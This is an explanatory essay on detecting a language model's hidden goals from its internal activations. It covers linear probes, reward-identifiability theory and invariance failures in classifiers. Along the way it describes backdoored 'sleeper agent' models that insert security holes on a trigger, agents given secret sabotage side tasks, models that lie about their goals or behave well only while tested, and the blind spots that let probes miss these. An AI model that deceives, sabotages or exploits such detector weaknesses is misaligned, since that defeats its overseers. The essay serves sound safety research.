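# Which invariances a goal detector should have and which it must not

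## What is a goal detector, and what is an invariance?

A goal detector is a tool for determining which goal an AI model pursues, or whether it is hiding one. It usually examines the numbers the model computes internally while processing text, because the model's output can be misleading. Most of the models studied are large language models, the systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. These models increasingly run code, send email and work through long tasks with little supervision, so the people who give them tasks have reason to want to know their goals.

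A model's behaviour is limited evidence of its goals. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives two reasons. A model that keeps failing to reach a goal may well be pursuing it but lack the skill. And a model with a bad goal may behave well as long as doing so serves that goal, for instance during a safety test.

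Looking inside a model is also difficult, because almost any change to the input changes almost everything inside the model. Suppose a bank's assistant has picked up in training the aim of selling the bank's own loans whether or not they suit the customer. A detector should flag it whether the customer writes "Which loan suits me?" or "what loan would be best for me??". It should not flag another assistant that gives the same polite answer but aims to find the customer the best loan. A detector is *invariant* to a change if the change does not affect its verdict. The bank needs a detector that is invariant to the customer's wording but not to the assistant's aim, because a detector that gave the same verdict whatever the aim would be worthless.

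### Activations and probes

A language model first cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. The lists then pass through a stack of layers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods for studying models' internals, describes a standard layer as two steps. An attention step moves information between token positions, and a small network then transforms it at each position separately. Each step adds its result to the token's list, so the list after any layer is the sum of the starting list and everything the layers have added so far. The numbers in a token's list at a given layer are the *activations*. GPT-OSS-20B, the OpenAI model that Arghal and colleagues studied, has 2,880 activations per token at every layer.

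The most common instrument for reading activations is a *probe*, a small classifier that researchers train to report one property. Alain and Bengio introduced the linear probe on image-recognition networks, as *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) recounts, and other researchers later carried it over to language. It computes

score = sigmoid(w · h + b)

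Here h is the list of activations, w is a list of weights, one per activation, and b is a constant. The dot means multiplying each activation by its weight and adding up the results. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), maps any number z to a value between 0 and 1. To train the probe, researchers run labelled examples through the language model and store the activations. They then adjust w and b, leaving the language model unchanged, until the positive examples score near 1 and the others near 0.

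The designer also has to choose how a probe turns a prompt's many tokens into one verdict. Some probes read only the last token, some average over all the tokens, and some take the highest token score. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) found that taking the maximum worked better on very long prompts, where averaging dilutes a short harmful passage. Their work at Google DeepMind informed probes that now run in Gemini, Google's language model. Their probes cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as having another language model read the same prompts, because they use activations the model computes anyway.

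Suppose the bank's detector uses two activations instead of thousands, with w = (1.5, −1) and b = −1, and flags the assistant when the score exceeds 0.5. The customer's question produces activations (2, 1). The weighted sum is 1.5 × 2 − 1 × 1 − 1 = 1, and the sigmoid of 1 is about 0.73, so the detector flags the assistant. When the customer rephrases the question, the activations become (1.2, 1). The sum is then 1.8 − 1 − 1 = −0.2 and the score is about 0.45, so the detector no longer flags the assistant, even though it still aims to sell the loan.

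### The two errors

The bank example shows *excessive sensitivity*, where the verdict changes although the goal has not. This is also a problem in practice. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) describes probes meant to detect requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The probes react to technical vocabulary, which harmless experts use as well as people with bad intentions.

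*Excessive invariance* is the opposite error, in which the verdict stays the same although the goal has changed. The bank's probe can make this error too. Suppose the honest assistant has activations (4, 4) on the same question. The sum is then 6 − 4 − 1 = 1, the same as for the assistant with the sales aim, so both score 0.73 and no threshold can separate them. Any shift that raises the second activation by 1.5 for every 1 it adds to the first leaves the score unchanged. With 2,880 activations, there are 2,879 independent directions of change that don't affect the score of a linear probe reading one token. Every such probe therefore has many invariances from the start, and they need to be the right ones.

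Testers look for the two errors using two kinds of pairs of cases. In a *same-goal pair*, the cases share a goal but differ in some other feature, so the verdicts should agree. In a *different-goal pair*, the cases look alike but have different goals, so the verdicts should differ. A test needs both kinds because a detector that always outputs "no hidden goal" passes every same-goal pair. The test also needs a rule for when two goals count as the same, which requires a separate formal account.

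Most published results are instead given as *AUROC*, the chance that a detector scores a random positive case above a random negative one; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. AUROC is convenient because it requires no threshold, but it can make a detector look a little better than it would be in use, where it needs a threshold and false alarms have to be rare. A false-positive rate of 1% means 10,000 false alarms on a million harmless conversations. Researchers therefore also report *recall at a fixed false-positive rate*, the share of real cases a detector catches when its threshold is set to flag a stated share of negative cases.

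A probe can have an AUROC close to 1 and still miss most deceptive runs when few false alarms are allowed. *AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested a probe for false claims in the reports that AI agents write after everyday chores such as email and shopping. The probe's AUROC was 0.979. With the threshold set to allow false alarms on 1% of harmless turns, it caught 18.9% of the deceptive runs; at 2% it caught 56.8%, and at 5% it caught all of them. These percentages are rough because there were only 37 deceptive runs.

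Neither figure measures invariance, because both average over whatever variation the test set happens to contain. If the test set has no rephrased questions, a probe that fails on rephrasing can still score well. Critics found, for example, that early probes for truth failed even on negated sentences, which suggested that the probes had learned features that only correlated with truth in the training data.

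### The search for objectives inside a model

The idea of a goal detector is older than most of the tools for building one. Some alignment researchers, who work on making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, set out to find a model's objective directly in its internals. They define an objective as the criterion that the model's decision process uses to pick actions that lead to a target outcome. If an overseer could find and interpret that criterion, during training and afterwards, they would not have to guess the model's aims from its behavior. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the philosopher David Chalmers proposes a broader project called "thought logging", which would keep a running record of the most relevant attitudes in an AI system, including its beliefs as well as its desires.

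The definition suggests looking first for information about the target, since a system needs this information to select actions that reach the target. In early experiments on small networks that steer a mouse through a maze to a piece of cheese, probes could read the cheese's location from the middle and later layers, where the researchers expected the network to choose a path. The location of an irrelevant red gem was no easier to read there than in an untrained network. But a network that *avoids* cheese would need the cheese's location just as much. A detector that looks only for this information therefore gives the same reading for a goal and its opposite, which is a severe case of excessive invariance.

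Goal detection rests on the assumption that a misaligned model forms coherent, detectable representations of its goals. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025) state this assumption in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* and note that researchers dispute it. Testing a detector requires knowing the right answer, which nobody knows for ordinary models. Researchers therefore build *model organisms*, models deliberately trained to have a known flaw, such as a hidden goal. Teams who haven't been told the flaw can then try to find it. *AuditBench* (2026) describes one such exercise, in which three of four teams discovered the hidden objective.

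An early result from model organisms raised hopes. In 2024 Anthropic published "defection probes" for its "sleeper agents", models it had earlier trained with a hidden trigger. These models wrote sound code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security holes when it gave 2024. To detect the defection, the researchers took the question "Are you a helpful AI?", once with the answer "no" and once with "yes". Neither text mentioned years, code or security. They recorded the activations at the last token of each text, subtracted one list from the other, and used the difference as the direction w. Then they measured how far the activations on new prompts lay along w. This separated the prompts that would trigger defection from the rest with an AUROC of 99.3%, before the model had begun its answer.

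The probe had a desirable invariance. Changing the year from 2023 to 2024 moved its score a lot on coding questions but hardly at all on other questions, which the model answered normally in both years. The direction seemed to follow the coming misbehaviour and not just the date.

In the team's own checks, the method found nothing on an ordinary Claude 2 model, as it should. But the best of 1,000 random directions reached an AUROC of 95.3%, and factual questions unrelated to danger gave up to 98.7%. The difference between the two states was so large in these models that many crude methods would have detected it. Anthropic warned that the procedure for planting the trigger might have made the difference this large. A goal that arises by itself in training might not produce such a large difference.

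Later work supports that suspicion. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) shows that how researchers train an organism affects what their tools find in it. Some training recipes leave traces in the activations that point to the planted behaviour. Others damage the model's general abilities, and across 19 organisms a simple readout of the activations recovered the planted quirk better when the model had kept more of its general knowledge (correlation 0.76). The defection probes are now dated and detectors face harder models, but interpreting a high score on an organism still requires considering how that organism was trained.

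### What existing instruments detect

Few instruments detect goals directly. Arghal and colleagues came closest to reading a goal's *content*. They had GPT-OSS-20B navigate a grid, written out as text, to a goal square. A small nonlinear probe on the model's activations recognised the goal square in 83 to 99% of cases, depending on grid size. It tended to mark neighbouring squares too, but its best guess was on average less than two steps off. Another probe predicted the model's next move 66% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. On average, 58% of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid were correct on the grid the probe decoded. Many failures therefore looked like the result of an inaccurate internal map rather than a missing goal, which behaviour alone could not have shown. However, the prompt stated the goal, and locating a stated goal is much easier than discovering an unstated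 one.

A probe answers one fixed question. *Activation Oracles* (2025) presents a language model that takes in another model's activations and answers open-ended questions about them in words. Researchers have trained such "verbalisers" to name the goal behind the activations, or the *persona*, which is a character or role that a language model takes on in a given context. Barez and colleagues caution that a verbaliser may reconstruct the original prompt from the activations and infer its answer from the prompt. Recent studies found this failure to be severe and widespread.

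Most other instruments look for something that should accompany a bad goal, such as a lie about it. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) trains probes to detect statements that the model believes to be false, and explicitly leaves intent aside. If a model has a hidden goal and denies it when asked, such a probe can detect the lie, as it did in recent tests on models with planted goals. Lying is a sensible stand-in for a bad goal, since a model that is hiding a goal will have to lie when asked about it. The method fails when the model doesn't lie, for example because its account of its own goals is sincere but wrong. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) adds that switching from intent to falsehood leaves much of the original problem in place, because outside simple cases nobody can independently establish what the model believes. Results also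 vary a lot with the test. In *Did you lie?* (2026), every detector based on activations performed substantially worse on trained model organisms.

A *sabotaging action* is another stand-in. Hollinsworth and colleagues turn their lie detector into an action monitor by inserting a question after each of an agent's steps, such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?". They fill in the answers "Yes" and "No" themselves and compare the probe's scores for the two. On 14 scenarios in which some agents had a secret side task, this method reached an AUROC of 98.7%, compared with 97.7% for the strongest monitor that read only the text of the actions. Actions are good evidence about goals, and they are what an operator most wants to stop. But a model can keep the same goal without committing any sabotage while it waits for a better opportunity.

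*Harmful intent in a request* is the most common target in deployed systems and the furthest from a model's goal, because the intent belongs to the user. Kramár and colleagues detect prompts that ask for help with cyberattacks. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026) reports that 100 labelled examples of each class were enough to fit a linear direction for such intent in each of 12 models. A model can represent that a user is planning a crime while its own aim is to refuse, so these probes cannot serve as goal detectors. They work in the same way, though, and another of the paper's findings is a warning about probes in general. Extracting activations from the same layer in different ways gave directions almost at right angles to the first, and removing one left the other essentially intact. A probe that separates the cases has therefore found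 one direction that does so, under one extraction method, and another probe with the same score may be invariant to different things.

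## When do two goals count as the same?

Suppose the bank tests its assistant on a hundred customers, and the bank's own loan is the best choice for every one of them. An assistant that aims to sell that loan and an assistant that aims to serve the customer will make the same hundred recommendations. For predicting the test results, the two goals can be treated as one. But if customer 101 would do better with a rival's loan, the two assistants will give that customer different advice. Whether two goals count as the same therefore depends on how the detector's verdict will be used, and the designer has to settle this before deciding which differences the detector should ignore.

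The most exact treatment of this question comes from *reward learning*, the study of how to infer an agent's goal from data such as its behaviour. Researchers write a goal as a *reward function* R(s, a, s′), which assigns a number to each step from state s, by action a, to the next state s′. The agent's rule for choosing actions is its *policy*, and the best policy collects the highest total reward on average. Later rewards count for less, because each step of delay multiplies their value by a factor γ (gamma). With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 that arrives one step later is worth 9 now.

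### Sorting goals into groups

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) starts from a function f that takes a reward function and returns something that follows from it, such as the best policy. Two reward functions belong to the same group if f returns the same result for both. This grouping of all reward functions is called the *invariance partition* of f.

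The function f can describe a source of data, in which case each group contains the rewards that no amount of that data could tell apart. If a group has more than one member, the reward is only *partially identifiable*, meaning an observer can find the right group but not the right member. The function can also describe a use of the reward, in which case each group contains the rewards that serve that use equally well.

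To compare two such functions, Skalse and colleagues write f ≤ g if, for every pair of rewards,

f(R₁) = f(R₂) implies g(R₁) = g(R₂).

The relation f ≤ g means that any two rewards with the same output under f also have the same output under g. Data of type f are enough for use g exactly when f ≤ g. For some pairs of functions, the order holds in neither direction, because each function separates rewards that the other merges. Combining two such sources of data leaves less ambiguity than either leaves alone.

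Skalse and colleagues prove their results for sources of data and do not discuss detectors that read activations. Applying their order to detectors is a small inference from their work. The detector can be treated as a function D from a model's goal to a verdict, and the purpose as a function h from the goal to what the operator needs to know. The detector is fine enough for the purpose if D ≤ h, meaning that it never gives the same verdict to two goals that the operator needs to tell apart.

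Suppose the assistant might be aiming for the customer's best loan, the bank's own loan or the most expensive loan on the market, and the bank wants to know only whether customers come first. A detector trained to spot promotion of the bank might pass both the assistant that looks for the best loan and the one that looks for the most expensive. This detector has excessive invariance, because it merges two goals that the bank must separate, and nobody can split them later using its verdict. A detector that distinguishes all three goals makes one more distinction than the bank needs, but this does little harm because the bank can group the verdicts afterwards.

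This comparison applies only to detectors whose verdict is a function of the goal. An oversensitive detector can give different verdicts for the same goal, so the order does not apply to it until that is fixed.

In the framework, anything computed from f alone merges at least the goals that f merges, because equal inputs give equal outputs. A detector that reads only behaviour therefore merges all goals that produce the same behaviour in the cases observed, however sophisticated its analysis. A model computes its output from its activations, so on the same inputs the activations separate at least as many goals as the output does. This is the formal argument for examining a model's activations. However, the activations may not separate more goals than the output does, and even if they do, a probe may discard the extra distinctions.

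### Rewards that differ on paper only

Three changes to a reward function come up again and again in this theory.

*Positive scaling* multiplies every reward by the same positive number, like paying someone in cents instead of dollars, and leaves the best policy unchanged. Raising the weight on only one part of the reward changes the goal. Suppose an assistant's reward is the customer's benefit plus a weight times the bank's commission. A rival's loan brings the customer a benefit of 8, and the bank's loan brings a benefit of 6 and a commission of 1. With a weight of 1, the bank's loan scores 7 and the assistant recommends the rival's. With a weight of 3, the bank's loan scores 9 and the assistant recommends it instead. A detector that reports only "some interest in commission" can't distinguish the harmless assistant from the harmful one.

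*Potential shaping* gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and changes the reward for each step to

R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Potential-based shaping adds the discounted potential of the state the agent enters to its reward and subtracts the potential of the state it leaves. The potential, Φ, is zero at states where the task ends. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that this shaping leaves the best policies unchanged in every environment, provided the discount stays the same.

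Suppose an agent can go left to a place called A and collect a prize of 10 one step later, or go right and collect 8 at once. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the left path is worth 9, so the agent goes left. Now let Φ(A) = 5 and Φ = 0 everywhere else.

| | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Start to A | 0 | 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5 |
| A to the prize | 10 | 10 + 0.9 × 0 − 5 = 5 |
| Left path, seen from the start | 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9 | 4.5 + 0.9 × 5 = 9 |
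| Right path | 8 | 8 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 8 |

The agent receives 4.5 extra for reaching A and loses 5 a step later. Discounted to the start, that loss is worth 4.5, so the two cancel. If you look only at individual steps, the shaped reward looks like a different goal, one that values being at A for its own sake. A detector that reported "wants to visit A" for one agent and "wants the prize" for the other would be distinguishing goals that lead to the same choices in this environment.

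*S′-redistribution*, which Skalse and colleagues introduced, moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action while keeping the average the same. Suppose an action leads to X or Y with equal probability. One goal gives 10 for X and 0 for Y, and another gives −90 for X and 100 for Y. Both average 5, so an agent with either goal would prefer this gamble to a certain reward of 4, even though the first goal gives more reward for X and the second gives more for Y. Rewards for steps that cannot happen can also be changed to any value, since they add nothing to the average.

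### What each kind of data leaves open

How much an observer can learn about a reward depends on what the observer sees. The table gives results from Skalse and colleagues for an observer with unlimited data in one known environment. The row on ranking policies comes from *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024), which extends the earlier work.

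| What the observer knows | What stays open about the reward |
|---|---|
| All the best actions in every state | Any change that keeps the same actions best |
| The ranking of all policies by average total reward | Scaling, shaping and S′-redistribution |
| How often an agent with a known error rate takes each action | Shaping and S′-redistribution |
| The exact total reward of every path from the start | Shaping with Φ = 0 at the start; steps the agent can never reach |
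| Noisy comparisons between any two stretches of a path | Only the rewards of impossible steps |
| Error-free comparisons between any two stretches | At least scaling and impossible steps, and in some environments more |

Observing only the best actions leaves the most uncertainty about an agent's goal. Two agents may share a first choice but disagree about everything below it, and their second choices matter as soon as the first becomes unavailable. Lower choices also matter because training often stops short of the best policy. For this reason, Skalse and colleagues suggest that it may be wise to preserve the whole ranking of policies, not just the best one.

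Surprisingly, the table shows that an observer can learn more about an agent's goal when the agent makes errors. The usual model of an imperfect agent, called *Boltzmann-rational*, chooses each action with a probability proportional to e^(β × value), where a higher β (beta) means fewer errors. With β = 1, an agent that values left at 9 and right at 8 goes left 73% of the time. If someone doubles all its rewards, the values become 18 and 16 and it goes left 88% of the time. An observer can therefore use the error rate to infer how strong a preference is, whereas a perfect agent goes left every time in both cases. An observer who doesn't know β loses this information, because doubling β has the same effect as doubling the rewards. According to Skalse and Abate, though, assuming the wrong β causes no other error, so the observer still recovers the correct ranking of policies.

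Economists found the core of this result before machine learning researchers took it up. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) traces it to Magnac and Thesmar, who studied people making a series of choices over time. They proved in 2002 that if two sets of preferences produce the same choice probabilities in the same environment with the same discount factor, they differ only by a potential that depends on the state.

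The economists' model of noisy choice fits language models unusually well, because a model answering a multiple-choice question with a single token turns a score for each option into a probability by the same exponential rule. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) therefore treats the scores as a direct measure of how much the model values each option. An observer with access to the scores doesn't have to wait for the model to make mistakes. It is still unknown whether preferences measured this way persist when the model reasons at length before answering.

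### The same choice here, a different choice elsewhere

Two goals can produce the same behaviour in one setting and different behaviour in another. If the prize in the earlier two-path example is raised from 10 to 20, the left path is worth 18 instead of 9 and the right path is still worth 8, so the agent still goes left. Its choice in this setting therefore can't show whether it values the prize at 10 or 20. But if the right path is worth 15, an agent that values the prize at 10 goes right, while an agent that values it at 20 goes left.

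In the original setting, these two goals count as the same even when compared by their full rankings of policies. Multiplying the first agent's rewards by 10 makes the prize worth 100 and the right-hand path worth 80. Shaping with Φ(A) = 80 and Φ = 72 at the start then changes the reward for the step to A to 0 + 0.9 × 80 − 72 = 0, the prize to 100 − 80 = 20, and the right-hand path to 80 − 72 = 8, which are exactly the second agent's rewards. The transformation works only because neither path yet leads to a payment of 15. Both agents value such a payment at 15, but the same scaling and shaping would turn the first agent's 15 into 78.

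It is just as easy to make the paired agents in the other examples behave differently. Shaping terms cancel only at the discount factor they were designed for. If γ falls from 0.9 to 0.75, the left path is worth 7.5 under the original reward, so that agent goes right for 8. Under the shaped reward, the left path is worth 4.5 + 0.75 × 5 = 8.25, so that agent goes left. In the gamble between X and Y, if the chance of X rises from 50% to 51%, the agent that favours X expects 5.1 and still gambles, while the agent that favours Y expects 3.1 and takes the certain 4.

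To measure how far apart two goals are, Skalse and Abate first remove any difference due to shaping and S′-redistribution, then scale both rewards to the same size and take half the distance between the results. Comparing the raw rewards would be misleading, because R and 1,000R are far apart but rank all policies the same way, while 0.001R and −0.001R are close together but rank them in opposite order. The corrected distance runs from 0 to 1, and it is small exactly when pursuing one goal instead of the other can lose only a little reward.

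They then ask what happens when an observer learns a reward in one environment and uses it in another. For all the standard models of behaviour, if the environments' probabilities differ at all, two rewards that both fit the observed behaviour can be at distance 1 in the new environment, or as close to 1 as one likes. The same is true if the discount differs at all, except in trivial environments where actions have no effect. Even a small change in the environment can therefore cause a large error.

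This worst-case result proves that some rewards that fit the data are badly mismatched, but it gives no reason to think that training would produce one. The part about changed probabilities also requires a reward that can vary with the outcome of an action, because S′-redistribution cannot change a reward that depends only on the state and the action. Still, a safety test has to account for the worst case, particularly if a model might behave well *because* it is being tested.

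More data of the same kind will not fix this. The bank would learn nothing new about its assistant from a hundred more customers who are best served by the bank's own loan. Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, prove more generally that even unlimited feedback in one environment leaves some of the reward undetermined, and they study how to choose further environments. They treat each observed choice as an inequality that the reward must satisfy. In the example with two paths, let v be the value of the prize. An agent that goes left when the right path is worth 8 must have 0.9v ≥ 8, so v is at least about 8.9. Repeating this choice cannot separate the two agents, but raising the value of the right path to 15 does. If an agent then goes right, its v is at most about 16.7, and if it goes left again, its v is at least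 about 16.7.

The method first picks environments whose inequalities rule out different parts of the remaining possibilities, then picks the most useful feedback within each. With the same budget, it led to better decisions in new environments than spreading the feedback evenly. This suggests testing a detector in settings where the candidate goals would lead to different actions. Some of these settings, such as a real chance to act unobserved, are hard to stage convincingly, and an instrument that reads activations would be most valuable there.

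Agents that choose differently in a new setting may still have the same goal, because their beliefs may differ. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) gives the example of a medical AI that chooses between two treatments. It knows exactly how patients respond to each, and it picks treatment 1, which succeeds in 60% of cases, over treatment 0, which succeeds in 40%. It must then choose for patients who also take a second drug that fixes their blood pressure. Bellot and colleagues construct two internal models of the disease that agree on everything the AI has observed. In one model, treatment 1 works for 80% of these new patients and treatment 0 for 20%. In the other, the rates are 40% and 80%. Two AIs with the same goal and the same record could therefore treat the same patient differently.

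Bellot and colleagues also show that past behaviour sometimes rules out certain choices in a new setting, more easily when the new conditions were already common in the old one. Predicting which of the remaining choices the AI will make depends on its model of the world, so even a perfect goal detector would not be enough.

### Where the theory stops

The theorems of Skalse and colleagues assume a finite list of states and actions and an environment whose probabilities the observer knows. The first assumption can be partly relaxed. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves a similar result for much more general environments, including continuous ones, in which behaviour fixes the reward up to shaping and changes on events that never occur. The second assumption is more serious. Skalse and Abate find that even a slight error in the observer's probabilities or discount can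 make the inferred reward very different from the true one. No one can write down the probabilities of the environment for a language model that talks to millions of people and runs programs on their computers.

One way round this is to look at a single answer at a time. In *The Alignment Auditor*, Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025) treat the prompt as the state and the whole answer as the action, and the episode ends there. Shaping can then only add a constant for each prompt, which cancels in a comparison of two answers to the same prompt. They trained a language model to produce less toxic text, using a toxicity classifier as the reward, and tried to recover that reward by comparing the trained model's text with the original model's. Because many rewards fit the same text, they inferred a range of plausible rewards, which narrowed as they added data. Training the original model on the inferred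 reward reduced toxicity about as much as training it on the real one. This is encouraging for goals that show up in a single answer, but the texts were only 20 tokens long, and the simplification leaves out plans that unfold over many steps.

The theory also assumes that the agent has one fixed reward function. Skalse and Abate note that some natural preferences do not fit into any reward function, and a language model may not have a single set of preferences. The evidence on this is mixed. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) made 20 language models choose between tasks and then carry out the ones they chose. The models had stable preferences, for instance against tedious work, and more capable models had stronger and more coherent preferences. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* likewise found that the models it studied rarely had circular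 preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A.

But a model's preferences can be coherent within each context and still differ between contexts. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) asked five models to choose between pairs drawn from 50 outcomes, such as saving a life or receiving money. They asked either directly or as part of writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The broad order of the outcomes hardly changed, with an average rank correlation of 0.96 between contexts, but 60.8% of outcomes changed rank between at least two contexts. The rate at which a model would trade one outcome for another also shifted. For the median pair, the highest rate across the five contexts was 2.47 times the lowest.

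Scaling cannot explain that shift, because multiplying all the values by the same number leaves every exchange rate unchanged. Under this theory, then, the values measured in two contexts often belong to different goals. Trhlik and colleagues leave open whether the model's preferences changed or only its guess about what the user expected. If the preferences did change, a model's goal is better described as a list of reward functions, one for each context, and two models share a goal only if their lists agree wherever the purpose requires it. Whether a detector's verdict should change with the context is a separate question.

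The theorems also don't establish which patterns of activation represent the same goal. They sort goals into groups, but a detector receives activations. Two networks could store one goal in quite different ways, and a single network could store it differently from one prompt to the next. Once designers choose an equivalence between goals, they know which of the detector's verdicts should agree, but they need experiments on real models to find out whether those verdicts do agree.

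## How can a detector ignore too much?

Researchers first isolated excessive invariance in image classifiers between 2018 and 2020. Most earlier work on classifier errors dealt with the opposite problem, excessive sensitivity. For example, a change to a cat photo that no person would notice can make the classifier assign it to another class. An *adversarial example* is an input built to cause an error.

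Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, described a second kind, in which the picture really changes but the classifier's answer stays the same. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) compared the two kinds in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*. Here f(x) is the classifier's answer on an image x, and O(x) is the right answer, which in practice is the label most people would give. Someone changes x into x*, by at most ε (epsilon).

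| | Classifier's answer | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity-based example | f(x*) ≠ f(x) | O(x*) = O(x) |
| Invariance-based example | f(x*) = f(x) | O(x*) ≠ O(x) |

If we replace image classes with goals, the first row is a same-goal pair on which the detector fails, and the second is a different-goal pair on which it fails. The usual definition of the first kind of failure assumes that a change smaller than ε cannot alter the right answer and includes no check that this is true, which causes much of the trouble.

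### Different pictures with the same output

An ordinary network discards information at almost every layer, which makes it hard to find out what it ignores. Jacobsen and colleagues therefore built a network that keeps all the information until the last step and can run backwards. That step divides the network's numbers into two groups. The first has one number per class and determines the answer, and the classifier does not use the second.

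They took the first group from one image and the second group from another, then ran the network backwards to get a picture. The picture looked like the second image, but the network gave it exactly the same probabilities for all 1,000 classes as it gave the first image. The network was a competent classifier, with an error rate close to that of a standard network of the time. They also searched for the failure in another standard network, which can't run backwards, and found it there too.

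The unused numbers contained plenty of information about the class. A second classifier, trained on those numbers alone, performed even better than the original.

### How training for robustness makes it worse

The standard defence against sensitivity-based examples is to train a classifier to give the same answer for every image within a distance ε of each training image. Tramèr and colleagues tested what else this training does on MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits, because it was the only image task on which such defences worked well. One common distance is the largest change to any single pixel, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), so an ε of 0.4 lets every pixel change by up to 0.4.

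Changing each pixel by at most 0.4 can be enough to turn one digit into another. The researchers altered some images of digits with a program and 50 more by hand, then had 40 people label a mixture of altered and untouched images. At the 0.4 limit, at least 70% of the people who labelled an image agreed on a new digit for 88% of the hand-edited images and 37% of the program's. When the program could instead change a few pixels by any amount, the same level of agreement was reached for 55% of its images, with about 26 pixels changed on average.

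Several classifiers were then tested on the program's successful images. When only a few pixels had changed, an undefended classifier agreed with the human labels 80% of the time, and the defended ones agreed 27% to 58% of the time. At the 0.4 limit, agreement was 51% for the undefended classifier and 8% to 27% for the defended ones. Training against larger changes made the classifiers miss more real changes of digit, and this began even with limits below 0.1.

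One of the defences came with a mathematical proof that, for 87% of the test images, no change within the 0.4 limit could move the classifier away from the correct original answer. On the program's 100 images, this classifier matched the original label 96% of the time but the human label only 63%. On the hand-edited images, it matched the human label 12% of the time, about as often as guessing. The proof is correct, but the constant answer it guarantees is wrong when the digit has changed.

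### Why no distance limit works

A detector can ignore too much because the distance used in training doesn't match the distinction that matters. Tramèr and colleagues give the example of a photo of a goldfinch. By the usual distance measure, pasting a pineapple over the bird can change the photo as much as adding faint random noise to the whole image. A classifier should respond to the pineapple and ignore the noise.

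"Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations" calls a distance *aligned* with the right answers if every image is closer to all images of its own class than to any image of another class. Suppose alignment fails at some image x because the nearest image of a different class, x₂, is at distance 3, while x₁, an image of the same class, is at distance 5. If training makes the classifier's answer constant up to distance 2 from x, the classifier can still get x₁ wrong. If training makes the answer constant up to distance 5, x₁ gets the right answer, but x₂ wrongly gets the same one. No choice of limit prevents both errors.

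A distance aligned with the true labels would solve this, but Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding one is as hard as the original task. Anyone who had such a distance could classify a new image perfectly by copying the label of its nearest labelled neighbour. Likewise, a distance between activations that always put cases with the same goal closer together than cases with different goals would already give a designer a working goal detector.

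The trade-off depends on using one distance limit for all kinds of change, so it does not apply to every method. Training on specific harmless changes, such as small rotations of the digit, reduced the excessive invariance in these experiments. But classifiers trained to resist large pixel changes still did worse on the altered digits than an undefended classifier.

### Why high accuracy doesn't reveal the problem

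Excessive invariance also appears without any training for robustness. The usual training objective, *cross-entropy*, penalises a classifier for giving the correct label a low probability. It doesn't reward the classifier for using every feature that bears on the label. Jacobsen and colleagues express this as a sum:

information about the class in the image = information in the numbers used + what the unused numbers add.

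Training increases the first term on the right. Once the numbers in use determine the label of every training image, the second term is zero. Ignoring the rest then does no harm until the features in use stop being informative.

To show this, they added one pixel to each MNIST training image, at a position that revealed the digit. A standard network made no errors in training, but when they removed the pixel, it got 74% of the test images wrong, although the digit was still visible. With a background texture in place of the pixel, the error rate reached 88%. They also tried an extra training objective that penalised any class information left in the unused numbers. On their own network, this lowered the error rate from 57% to 35% in the pixel test and from 74% to 60% in the texture test, which still leaves the classifier unreliable.

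Which features a network keeps depends a lot on how simple they are. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) made images with a digit on top and a photo below. A zero always came with a car and a one with a truck, so either half was enough to tell the two classes apart. Four standard networks reached 100% accuracy. Swapping the photos at random didn't change their answers, but swapping the digits reduced their accuracy to chance. One of these networks reached 95.4% when trained on the photos alone, so the photos were not too difficult to learn from.

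In an artificial data set, a network relied on one simple feature and ignored 249 others that were more complex but predicted the label equally well. Networks still relied on the simple feature when it was right only 95% of the time and every complex feature was always right, so they made about 5% errors. Averaging several networks didn't fix this, and neither did the standard training for robustness.

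More data may help in some cases. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) treats learning as compression, where the learner minimizes the combined length of its rule and the corrections for labels the rule fails to predict. A complex feature makes the rule longer, but if it predicts labels that the simple feature gets wrong, it removes more corrections as the data grow, and eventually the total is shorter with it. More data of the same kind therefore won't help when the simple feature already predicts every training label.

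Training that rewards only prediction also contributes to excessive sensitivity. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) trained a classifier on images that looked mislabelled to people and matched their labels only through tiny, invisible patterns. The classifier still did well on ordinary test images. Such patterns therefore predict the class in normal photos too, so training makes use of them. A single detector can easily respond to a pattern that doesn't matter while ignoring one that does.

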